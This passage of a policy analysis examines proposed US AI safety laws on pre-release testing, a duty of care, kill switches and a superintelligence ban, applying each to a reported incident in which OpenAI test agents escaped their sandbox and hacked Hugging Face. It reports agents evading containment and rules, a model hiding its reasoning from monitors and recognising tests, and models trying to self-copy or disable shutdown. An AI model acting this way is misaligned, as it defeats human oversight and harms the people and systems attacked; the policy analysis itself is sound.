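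Warner told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible", but it would delegate more regulatory power than S. 2938, because the board could make binding rules without going back to Congress. Roll Call's account of the bill mentions no power to veto a particular model, though the board might come close to having one if it could penalise a company for releasing a model that did not meet its standards.

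Schatz argued for binding rules because he doubted that companies heading for some of the largest stock market launches in history would put safety ahead of their value to investors. On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which allows passage without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Cruz objected, partly because he thought the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority.

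### Delay, leaks, expertise and missed dangers

Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee mostly worried about falling behind China. Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged fears about the technology but said the country had to keep innovating. A 45-day wait matters when companies replace their models so quickly. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so under Warner's September bill it would have had to give the board access by 20 July. If every significant update required a new 45-day wait, the total delay would be much longer.

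Warner answered in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) that the country could have stronger safety without losing the race. The bills' design partly supports him. Restricting a model's release delays sales, but the company can keep training the model and using it internally, and can run its own final checks during the same weeks. Chinese developers would gain some time in the market, but American research would not have to stop. The objection is even weaker against S. 2938, which sets no fixed waiting period.

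Leaks are a more serious problem for S. 2938. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying to train it, and an office holding weights from every leading developer would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The bill makes the tests classified but has no rules on how the department should store the materials or when it should return them. NetChoice, a technology industry group, similarly warned that the audits and data-sharing requirements in a House draft could put trade secrets at risk, ArcaMax reported.

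The department might not need to take copies of models. It can request only what the programme needs, and its staff could do much of the testing on the developer's computers. It also has long experience of guarding nuclear weapons secrets. Models may not be safe with their developers either. Casar wrote that OpenAI's answers to him revealed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices". Still, a second copy gives thieves another chance to steal the model. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring on-site testing wherever possible, which would do little to hinder the programme.

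The best argument against S. 2938 as written is that few people have the expertise to do the testing, and AI companies want to hire them too. The bill gives the department three months to set up a programme whose testers match sophisticated attackers, but provides no new funding. The department could start with the national laboratories' scientists, supercomputers and classified facilities. Britain's institute shows that a government can build a team able to catch a leading model misbehaving, but a programme without its own budget would struggle to do the same.

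Even expert testers can miss problems. Coxon said models now routinely recognise tests, and Blumenthal's letter cites OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra was "less monitorable" than its predecessors and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew someone was monitoring it. A model that behaves well only during tests could get a clean report from the government, which the public might trust more than one from the company.

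This is a reason to give testers deeper access. With the weights and training data, they can study how a model works internally and how its developer trained it, as well as how it behaves. They can also learn from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. At Hawley's hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, recommended that developers preserve these records, but S. 2938 does not require it. The bill also sets no pass mark, which is an advantage here because a mistaken result would not amount to official permission to release the model.

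### How the bills would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI did not plan to release the internal prototype behind most of the break-in, so a rule that applies only before release would not have covered it. Under Warner's September bill, the 45-day period would never have started for the prototype. The board would have had early access to GPT-5.6, but that model played only a small part in the break-in. The July bill has the same limit.

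The ban on deployment in S. 2938 would not have applied either. The bill defines deployment as an action the developer takes to give access to a system outside its own custody, and OpenAI's staff were using the prototype in-house. The agents got out onto the internet, but OpenAI had not chosen to give anyone outside the company access to them.

The duty to cooperate with the Energy Department reaches further because it starts with training. If S. 2938 had been in force and the prototype was above the computing threshold, officials could probably have demanded access to it in the spring. OpenAI could have argued that a model it never meant to sell was not made for use in commerce, which the definition of a covered developer requires. But OpenAI was already a covered developer if GPT-5.6 passed the threshold, and the bill does not clearly limit the department's requests to products on sale.

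The department could have used that access only if it knew the prototype existed, and the bill does not require developers to announce new models or report incidents. If it had tested the prototype for hacking, it might have seen agents leave their assigned task and look for ways around the rules, as the British testers did with GPT-5.6 Sol. It could then have warned OpenAI and recommended stronger containment, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop using the prototype or to change how it ran ExploitGym.

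Other provisions of Warner's September bill might have done more. Its board could have set binding standards for isolating agents during tests, if the board's authority over security controls extends to models in internal use. The bill's requirement to report safety incidents within 30 days is less promising. If the internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed by 26 May had counted as a safety incident, a report would have been due by 25 June, two weeks before the agents turned to Hugging Face. If the 30 days had started only on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, the report would have been due on 19 August, nearly a month after the company told the public.

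Several advocates wanted Congress to move the tests earlier. Hobbhahn proposed mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, with evaluators embedded in the company. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition of 20 organisations called for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". Either change would bring models like the prototype within the law. Either would also greatly strengthen the argument about delay, because a company would have to wait before using a new model in its own research as well as before selling it.

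Earlier testing would not have been enough in this case, because the test itself created the danger. Government testers looking for the same hacking abilities would have to take similar risks. A testing law therefore also needs rules for how testers isolate the agents, who watches them, and who must stop the run when an alert comes in. S. 2938 would produce only recommendations on containment, which would not bind the government's own testers.

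## A legal duty of care: the Senate draft by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz

The testing bills would give officials more information about a model, but they mostly leave open what its developer has to do to make it safe. In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would address this with one broad obligation. They were John Thune of South Dakota, the Republican majority leader, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described their bill as the one most likely to lead to action that year. The senators did not publish it, so this section relies on what aides and lobbyists told reporters about its terms.

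### Reasonable steps instead of a checklist

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, without a fixed list of steps. American workplace law has both specific rules and a general duty. Federal rules require construction firms to protect workers from falls of six feet or more, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. The general duty clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. If a new machine throws off hot metal, the employer has to deal with the hazard even if no rule covers that machine.

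The Frontier Act is closer to the six-foot rule, since it mostly lists documents and deadlines. A general duty can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, which is an advantage with AI agents. Few people drafting a law in 2025 would have thought to forbid message boards in a software cache. But under a general duty, a company learns whether its precautions were good enough only when an official or a judge examines them.

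Courts have ways of deciding what is reasonable. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Under this test, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which B < P × L. If an accident would cost $1 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening, a precaution that would prevent it is worth up to $1 million.

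This is hard to apply to frontier AI because nobody knows P. Someone who puts the chance at one in 100 would want the company to spend up to $10 million, while someone who puts it at one in a million would stop at $1,000. Courts and insurers can look at past cases for ordinary accidents, but a law meant to prevent catastrophes has to take effect before there is a record of them.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had already proposed a duty of care for chatbots. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, her draft would require developers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users caused by the chatbots' design. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes this as a move towards product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. The duty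 in the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft is narrower because it covers only catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

### What aides and lobbyists described

Most of the reported terms come from two Reuters articles by Courtney Rozen: *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026), published on 11 September, and *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), published on 14 September. She said what kind of person supplied each detail but did not name her sources.

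| Reported term | Who described it to Reuters |
| --- | --- |
| AI developers would have a duty of care | Two Senate aides |
| The goal would be to prevent "catastrophic risks" | One Senate aide |
| The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| The government could block the release of certain models it considered unsafe | A Senate aide and another person familiar with the talks |
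| Federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block a release | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| States could not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks | Two Senate aides |

The two articles may rely on the same few people, so each only weakly confirms the other. Everything was still under negotiation, including how much power the government would have.

The senators have publicly confirmed less than the aides described. Klobuchar told Reuters that the bill would require developers to work with government experts to "verify and test models". Cruz wrote on X that it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which could mean a much narrower law than the one the aides described. Neither senator mentioned blocking a model in these statements. Stan reported that the main fight was over who would run the safety tests.

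The reported draft would let officials block a model's release, which would be a large change. Earlier in the summer, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners for about two weeks while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it. A White House official said afterwards that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

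### How a dispute over one model would run

Suppose a company is about to release a model that gives unusually good advice on making a dangerous virus. On the terms in the Reuters articles, a dispute could run like this:

1. The commerce secretary asks the company to prove that it has taken reasonable precautions.
2. The company sends its test results and describes its safeguards, such as filters that stop the model from answering questions about dangerous viruses.
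3. The secretary is not satisfied and sends government auditors, who test the model and get past the filters.
4. The government decides that the model is unsafe and blocks its release.
5. The company challenges the decision in federal court, and a judge upholds the block or lifts it.

The order of the last two steps is uncertain. Rozen wrote that companies could challenge a decision to block a model, which implies that officials could act first. But the financial news service Newsquawk, summarizing a Punchbowl News report, mentions an "ongoing injunction power" for the Commerce Department. Courts normally issue injunctions, so the department might have to persuade a judge before it could block a model.

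If officials could act before going to court, the company would lose sales while the case went on. The judge might also consider only whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence, as courts often do when they review government agencies. If the department had to go to court first, it would have to prove its case, and the company might release the model before the hearing. If anyone could download the model, a later ruling would do little good because nobody could recall the copies.

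It is also unclear whether a company that met its duty of care could still have its model blocked. The duty concerns how the company behaves, whereas a block depends on how dangerous the model is. The company in the example might have used the best filters available and still have a model that could help someone make a weapon. If reasonable precautions are a defence against a block, the government might have to allow the release of a model that nobody yet knows how to make safe. If they are not, the duty of care matters much less than the definition of "unsafe", which the public does not have.

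The Frontier Act sets a threshold of danger and a time limit for its emergency orders. But nobody has reported how long a block under the Senate draft would last, what a company could do to have it lifted, or whether the company could keep using the model internally.

The Commerce Department would also need people to do the audits. The obvious candidates work at CAISI. Lau and colleagues reported that its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months in the job.

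### From the earlier bill to a draft without a public text

An earlier AI bill from Thune and Klobuchar, the AI Research, Innovation and Accountability Act, cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in the previous Congress but never became law. It was among several AI bills that "kind of got stuck in the lame duck" (the session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January), according to Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*. The bill would have created a certification regime, which is closer to a checklist than to a duty of care because companies have to meet existing standards.

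Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) names Cruz among a few Republican senators who kept AI measures out of must-pass legislation, including one that would have authorised the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI. Cruz saw such bills as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. Less than two years later, he was negotiating a bill that would let the Commerce Department send auditors into AI companies.

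Thune's position had also moved. In 2025 he wanted as little regulation as possible (Axios, 2025, *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*). By 14 September 2026 he was saying of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Nine days later he said that the threats were real and that President Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). On 14 September, however, Trump himself had said that existing powers were already adequate, which Rozen took as a sign that he would not sign a bill with new rules.

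Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce their bill the following week. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on an unpublished draft. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. The senators do not appear to have released a text by early December, so there is no official wording to compare with the aides' descriptions.

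The senators may have held back because of disagreements with Anthropic, which wanted the law to require public disclosure of the risks from its systems and objected to the injunction power. Newsquawk reported that, according to Punchbowl's unnamed sources, the senators were close to proposing a bill when these disagreements put it on hold. This account is second-hand, and the senators may have had other reasons to stop.

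A bill drafted by Anthropic leaked in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that safety advocates complained the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) noted that it was unusual for the company to be on the defensive about safety. It is unclear whether the senators had used any of Anthropic's text, but the complaint fits the Punchbowl account, in which Anthropic accepted more disclosure and resisted giving the government a standing power to intervene. Still, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, and the company had endorsed an Illinois safety law that the governor signed in July.

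### The coalition letter of 16 September

While the talks were still going on, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, to say what any AI framework should contain. The letter, which ARI published, had an unusually broad set of signatories. They included Consumer Reports, the children's media group Common Sense Media, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and several organisations that work on catastrophic risks from AI. The signatories asked for three things as a minimum:

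- The government, and not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent audits of advanced models should be mandatory.
- Federal law should be a floor, so that states could add stricter rules.

A duty of care would only partly meet the first demand. It would bind companies but let each choose its own precautions, which officials would judge afterwards. Congress could combine the two approaches, as workplace law does. The Commerce Department would write minimum standards, and the general duty would cover everything they miss.

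The draft comes closer to meeting the second demand, since government auditors would be independent of the company. However, the secretary could choose whether to send them, and a secretary who answers to a president opposed to new AI rules might seldom do so. The draft contradicts the third demand by blocking some state laws. But not all signatories treated the letter's minimum as a condition of their support. Public Knowledge signed the letter and also backed the Frontier Act, which overrides state laws too.

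The negotiators do not seem to have answered the letter directly. Two days before the letter, Thune had told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without hurting the country's position in the AI race. His argument supports a narrow law but gives no reason to let companies choose their own precautions against those threats. Klobuchar's call for government experts to test models is closer to what the coalition wanted. OpenAI had already asked Congress for common testing and independent assessment.

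The best argument for a general duty is that safety methods are changing quickly, so officials who write detailed standards may lock in poor methods. This is fairly convincing for methods such as checking whether a model is hiding its abilities, where researchers still disagree about what works. It is much less convincing for basic security, because a rule that agents in a hacking test must have no route to the internet would not go out of date soon.

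### What would have been reasonable at OpenAI

Whether the duty would have applied to the Hugging Face break-in depends first on which risks it covers. If the law dealt only with the biological and nuclear threats that Cruz mentioned, a hacking test would fall outside it. Cantwell also wanted government scientists to test models for sophisticated cyberattacks. Even if the law covered those, the damage at Hugging Face was far from catastrophic. But a duty of care concerns the risks a company takes as well as the harm that follows, and agents capable of that break-in might have done much worse elsewhere.

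Rozen's sources spoke of safe products and of blocking releases, but OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype behind most of the attack, so a power to block releases would not have helped. GPT-5.6 had gone through CAISI's tests before release, and copies of it with reduced safeguards still took part in the break-in.

If the law did cover models in internal use, whether OpenAI had met its duty of care would depend on the date. Turning off some safeguards was defensible at the start, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do and meant to keep the agents offline. It became harder to defend by 26 May, when some staff knew that agents had reached the internet, and harder still when staff let the run continue after the alert on 27 June.

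The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend. The repairs were a reasonable response to an outage, but the leaders still did not understand the agents' message board. Waiting until they understood it would have delayed one set of tests, and there was already good evidence that the agents could get out. Under Hand's test, the burden was small compared with the risk.

OpenAI could have argued that its precautions were normal for the industry. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Courts consider what other companies do, but need not accept it as good enough. In a 1932 case, Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no reliable radios for weather warnings, even though most other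 owners did not supply them either.

The commerce secretary would have made the initial judgement, which a judge might have reviewed and settled. But the secretary would have needed a reason to question OpenAI. The reported terms do not include a duty to report incidents, and Hugging Face did not disclose the attack until 16 July. If the secretary had asked in June, OpenAI could have described sandboxes that it meant to be offline. Auditors would have had to examine Artifactory, the internal software store, to learn that there was a way out.

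After the attack, the secretary could have demanded proof of better precautions, a power the senators who wrote to Altman lacked. It is unclear what would have happened if the proof was inadequate. Rozen's articles mention no fine for failing the duty, and the power to block a release would not deter a company that never planned to release the model.

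## Kill switches, shutdown orders and a ban on superintelligence

A power to block releases would not affect a model already running. Kennedy proposed that developers build advanced models with a kill switch, which would let people shut them down. A House bill by Lieu and Moran would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to use one. Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence so that nobody would build a system too powerful to shut down.

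Requiring a kill switch is like requiring an emergency stop button on a dangerous factory machine. A shutdown order is like letting a government inspector press the button, and a ban on superintelligence is like forbidding the machine. The button is useless if nobody notices a problem, and an inspector might press it for a bad reason. A ban works only if people can tell which machines it covers.

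### What it takes to shut down a model

A trained model is a file of weights that does nothing until a computer loads it and uses it to process requests, which engineers call inference. A popular model runs as many copies at once on servers in several data centres, so unplugging one machine would not stop it. But the developer usually controls the gateway that receives customers' requests, and can refuse requests there and then stop the programs on the servers. The weights stay in storage, so the developer can restart the model later.

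Staff often reach the model through separate internal systems, so closing the public gateway would leave those copies running. The software that carries out an agent's actions may also run on a customer's computer and contact the model for each decision. Cutting off the model prevents the agent from making further decisions, but any programs it has started keep running, and any passwords it has posted online stay there.

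A model is harder to shut down when copies of it run on other people's computers. Cloud companies host some models, so the developer needs either their cooperation or its own way to stop the copies. A few customers run models on private networks with no outside connection. The developer can only ask these customers to stop, unless it designed the software to need regular permission to run.

Nobody can reliably shut down a model once its weights have been stolen or made available to download. A site such as Hugging Face can remove the file, which prevents new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies. A developer could include a shutdown feature in the accompanying software, but anyone with the weights could run them on different software.

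Models may also resist shutdown by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that models had already tried all three. A switch is therefore more dependable if it works through equipment the model cannot reach, such as the power supply or network hardware, and if staff test it regularly.

### Kennedy's bill: the company decides

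On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. Kennedy said the bill would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use the switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026) described the bill the same way in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*.

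Kennedy warned that, in the worst case, recursive self-improvement could put a model beyond effective human control. In this process, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Press reports of the bill give no definition of an "advanced" model, no deadline for installing the switch and no penalty for failing to install it. The bill needs an appeals process less than Lieu and Moran's does, because it would not let any official order a shutdown.

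The requirement would change little for companies that host their own models, because they can already turn them off. It might make these companies check that the switch works on every copy. But a company that shuts down its main product loses revenue and angers customers, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence when it should act at once.

### The Lieu–Moran bill: the government can order a shutdown

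Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the break-in at Hugging Face. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, although The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* called the break-in the trigger for the bill. The sponsors used the break-in to promote a bill they had already drafted, which helps explain why it fits the case poorly.

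The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. As computing gets cheaper, an equally large model could fall below the threshold. The department would have to update the definitions every year, which could correct for this.

The bill imposes duties on any company that offers such a system to others through a hosted service or similar means and that, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. This could include a company that builds its product on another developer's model. The bill exempts organisations that use or provide the technology only for personal, academic or other non-commercial purposes.

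Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not explain how shutting down differs from stopping inference and cutting off users. Shutting down cannot mean erasing the model, because a company that received an order would have to preserve the weights. Within 180 days, the department would publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model, so companies might have to comply with the rules three months before they saw the standards.

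The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures for less serious cases, such as slowing the model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The homeland security secretary could issue an order only after consulting the commerce secretary and the head of national intelligence and finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would qualify:

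- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it fail.

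Only the item on deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), described a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill would also allow an order against a model that had hidden something trivial from a monitor. The order would have to be proportionate, so a full shutdown would be hard to defend in that case.

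In another respect, the power is narrower than its supporters suggested. Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill's text refers to credible risk only in the part about milder measures that companies might have to be ready to take. Even if officials learned that a model was about to cause a disaster, they could not issue an order without showing that an incident had already occurred. The Frontier Act's emergency power, by contrast, covers imminent danger.

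| Step | Deadline in the Lieu–Moran bill |
| --- | --- |
| Company reports an incident | 15 days after becoming aware of it |
| Company preserves the weights and activity records, notifies users and confirms that it has carried out the order | As soon as practicable |
| Company asks the department to reconsider | 48 hours after the order, which stays in force |
| Department answers | Five days after the request; no answer counts as a refusal |
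| Company asks the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order | 60 days after the order |

A company could therefore wait a week for the department's answer while its model was off. Unlike the Frontier Act, the bill sets no end date for an order.

The maximum fine would be $20 million a day for violating the bill's emergency-order provisions and $2 million a day for other violations. The department would have to hold a hearing first, and a company could avoid a fine for a minor or technical violation by correcting it within 30 days. The larger fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model would lose more revenue by obeying a shutdown order than it would pay in fines for ignoring it. But the attorney general could also sue, and defying a court order would be much riskier than paying the fine.

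Neither bill clearly reaches every copy of a model:

| Where the copy runs | Kennedy's bill, as reported | Lieu–Moran bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's servers, for customers | Covered | Covered |
| Developer's servers, for staff only | Probably not covered, because the bill concerns models for sale | Probably covered if the developer also sells access to large models |
| A cloud company's servers | Covered if the developer sells the model | Covered; the cloud company may have duties too |
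| A customer's private network | Covered if the developer sells the model, but hard to shut down | Unclear |
| Computers of people who downloaded the weights | A free download may not count as a sale | Probably not covered if the developer offers only downloads |

When the department updated the definitions, it would have to consider how developers make their weights available, so it could extend the shutdown duty to downloaded models. But developers still could not shut those models down, and the duty would probably force them to stop publishing the weights of their largest models. Lieu has concentrated on models that stay on the developer's servers. In a CNBC interview quoted in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), he argued that these were the urgent case because they were already hacking other companies.

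### The Sanders–Casar ban

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* described the bill as "forthcoming" at that point. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that Sanders released the legislation on 23 September. Congress did not vote on it before the recess.

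The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one. Under the first, the system matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so. Under the second, it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

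The first definition is much too broad for a permanent ban. It would cover a system that only matches people at a broad range of tasks, although "superintelligence" normally implies one that far exceeds them. Models on sale in September 2026 already did as well as skilled people at many kinds of programming, mathematics and writing. A prosecutor could argue that the ban covered them, and the bill would have a new agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The sponsors' press release described systems that "surpass human intelligence", which suggests they meant something more powerful.

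S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's US Senate bill, defines superintelligence more narrowly. A system must match or exceed people in most domains, work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The bill uses the term only to tell officials what to study. Sanders and Casar need the more exact wording because their bill would attach prison sentences to the definition.

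Their second definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test for it directly. Officials would have to infer whether a model could overthrow a government from separate tests of skills such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning. Experts could easily disagree about how much of each skill would be enough.

#### How the government would find a violation

The new cabinet-level agency would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and supervise the removal of those capabilities. The summary does not explain how the agency would learn about a system that a company kept secret.

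Inspectors would need to follow training as it happened and test the model at intervals, because tests on a finished model could only find a forbidden system after the company had built it. Even with such monitoring, an ability might appear between tests, or a model might detect a test and perform below its true level.

Large training runs need a lot of electricity and specialised hardware, which are harder to hide than software. An earlier Senate bill from Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), shows how officials might track these runs. It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average use of 16,000 American homes, and have the high-powered server racks or liquid cooling that AI hardware often needs. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each site's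 energy use, water use and finances, and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections.

Such records would show where the large computers are, but not what companies do with them. Companies can use the same data centre to train a new model or answer customers' questions. The agency would also need access to the companies' own records, and even then it could miss a capable model trained with much less computing power.

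#### The pause and the data centre moratorium

The September bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until the new agency was operating and had rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary sets no date for this and does not define advanced AI. A president could prolong the pause by failing to staff the agency, or shorten it by rushing out weak rules.

The March bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on a long list of subjects. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains, and prevent new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills. Congress would also have to pass a law expressly ending the moratorium. These conditions go well beyond preventing a catastrophe, so the moratorium could continue long after Congress had dealt with safety.

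Anyone who tried to violate or get around the September bill's ban or pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve them. Such severe penalties make the bill's vague definitions a bigger problem, since an engineer would need to know in advance whether a project was illegal.

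The sponsors' best argument is that companies have already accepted that development should stop in some circumstances. In their press release, the sponsors cite commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. A company cannot easily keep such a promise while its competitors carry on, but a legal pause would stop all American developers at once.

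### The Pro-Human AI Assembly

On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, called for limits on AI at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington. Roll Call reported that Trahan also spoke there. Sanders had a briefing with AI researchers planned for the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*.

Sanders and Bannon disagree about most of American politics, but both distrust large technology companies. Bannon signed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Sanders quoted it in the findings of his data centre bill. The statement allowed the prohibition to end once there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support. Sanders's September bill is stricter because its ban has no such condition.

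The event showed that concern about AI extended well beyond one party, but the speakers had not agreed on a bill. Trahan's Frontier Act would let companies keep developing more capable models, subject to safety plans and emergency orders. Bannon could not vote in Congress, though he had an audience among Trump's supporters.

### Vague definitions, political abuse and China

Paul objected to Kennedy's bill, saying that AI would soon be in products throughout the economy. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quoted him the next day arguing that Congress should first hear from people in the industry.

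Under the Lieu–Moran thresholds, using prescription software would not by itself bring a hospital under the law. But if the software relied on a large model and the government shut that model down, the hospital could lose the service. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the same problem for businesses. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules. It could also require companies to prepare a backup or an earlier version, though neither would help much if the older version had the same fault.

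The more serious objection to the Lieu–Moran bill is that an administration might misuse the power. The Next Web noted that the Trump administration would make the decision. A future administration of either party might also be tempted to punish a company it disliked, and the terms "concealment" and "loss of control" are loose enough to provide a pretext.

Lieu replies in *AI already too powerful* that the government already intervenes without suitable rules. He cites the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, which relied on export controls, which he calls a "blunt trade instrument" with no defined risk thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

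That is a good reason to write a procedure, and his bill provides for proportionate orders, a report to Congress and court review. But an administration could avoid the new procedure by using export controls again. Unlike the Lieu–Moran bill, the Frontier Act rules out such alternatives in cases of imminent catastrophic risk and requires the government to publish its final orders.

Kennedy's approach avoids the danger of political abuse by leaving the shutdown decision to companies. In polling cited by Lieu's office, 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down AI systems. Both bills would require this, and the reported results don't show whether voters wanted the government to give the order.

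The remaining objection is that the United States would fall behind China, which was Speaker Mike Johnson's reason for rejecting a moratorium. This objection has little force against a kill switch, since a company can keep developing a model while maintaining the means to turn it off. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the Lieu–Moran bill, argued, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Customers may trust a model more if its developer can stop it. The comparison works less well if the government can stop the model, because customers would also have to trust the government.

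The objection is much stronger against Sanders's pause. His bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The March bill would go further and ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws. Export controls might slow Chinese developers but would not stop them, and the American pause would begin before any treaty, which could take years to negotiate.

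The March bill's own findings illustrate this difficulty by quoting Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei as supporting a slowdown if other countries joined in. Sanders could reply that the danger of losing control does not depend on which country builds the system, so winning the race would not make Americans safe. That argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and nobody can control it. If either assumption is wrong, the United States would have given up part of its lead for little benefit.

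### What each bill would have done about the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI already had the ability that Kennedy's bill would require, and used it once its staff understood what the agents were doing. A kill switch would not have corrected the earlier decision to let a run continue after the alert on 27 June. Kennedy's bill also probably would not have covered the prototype behind most of the attack, because that prototype was not for sale.

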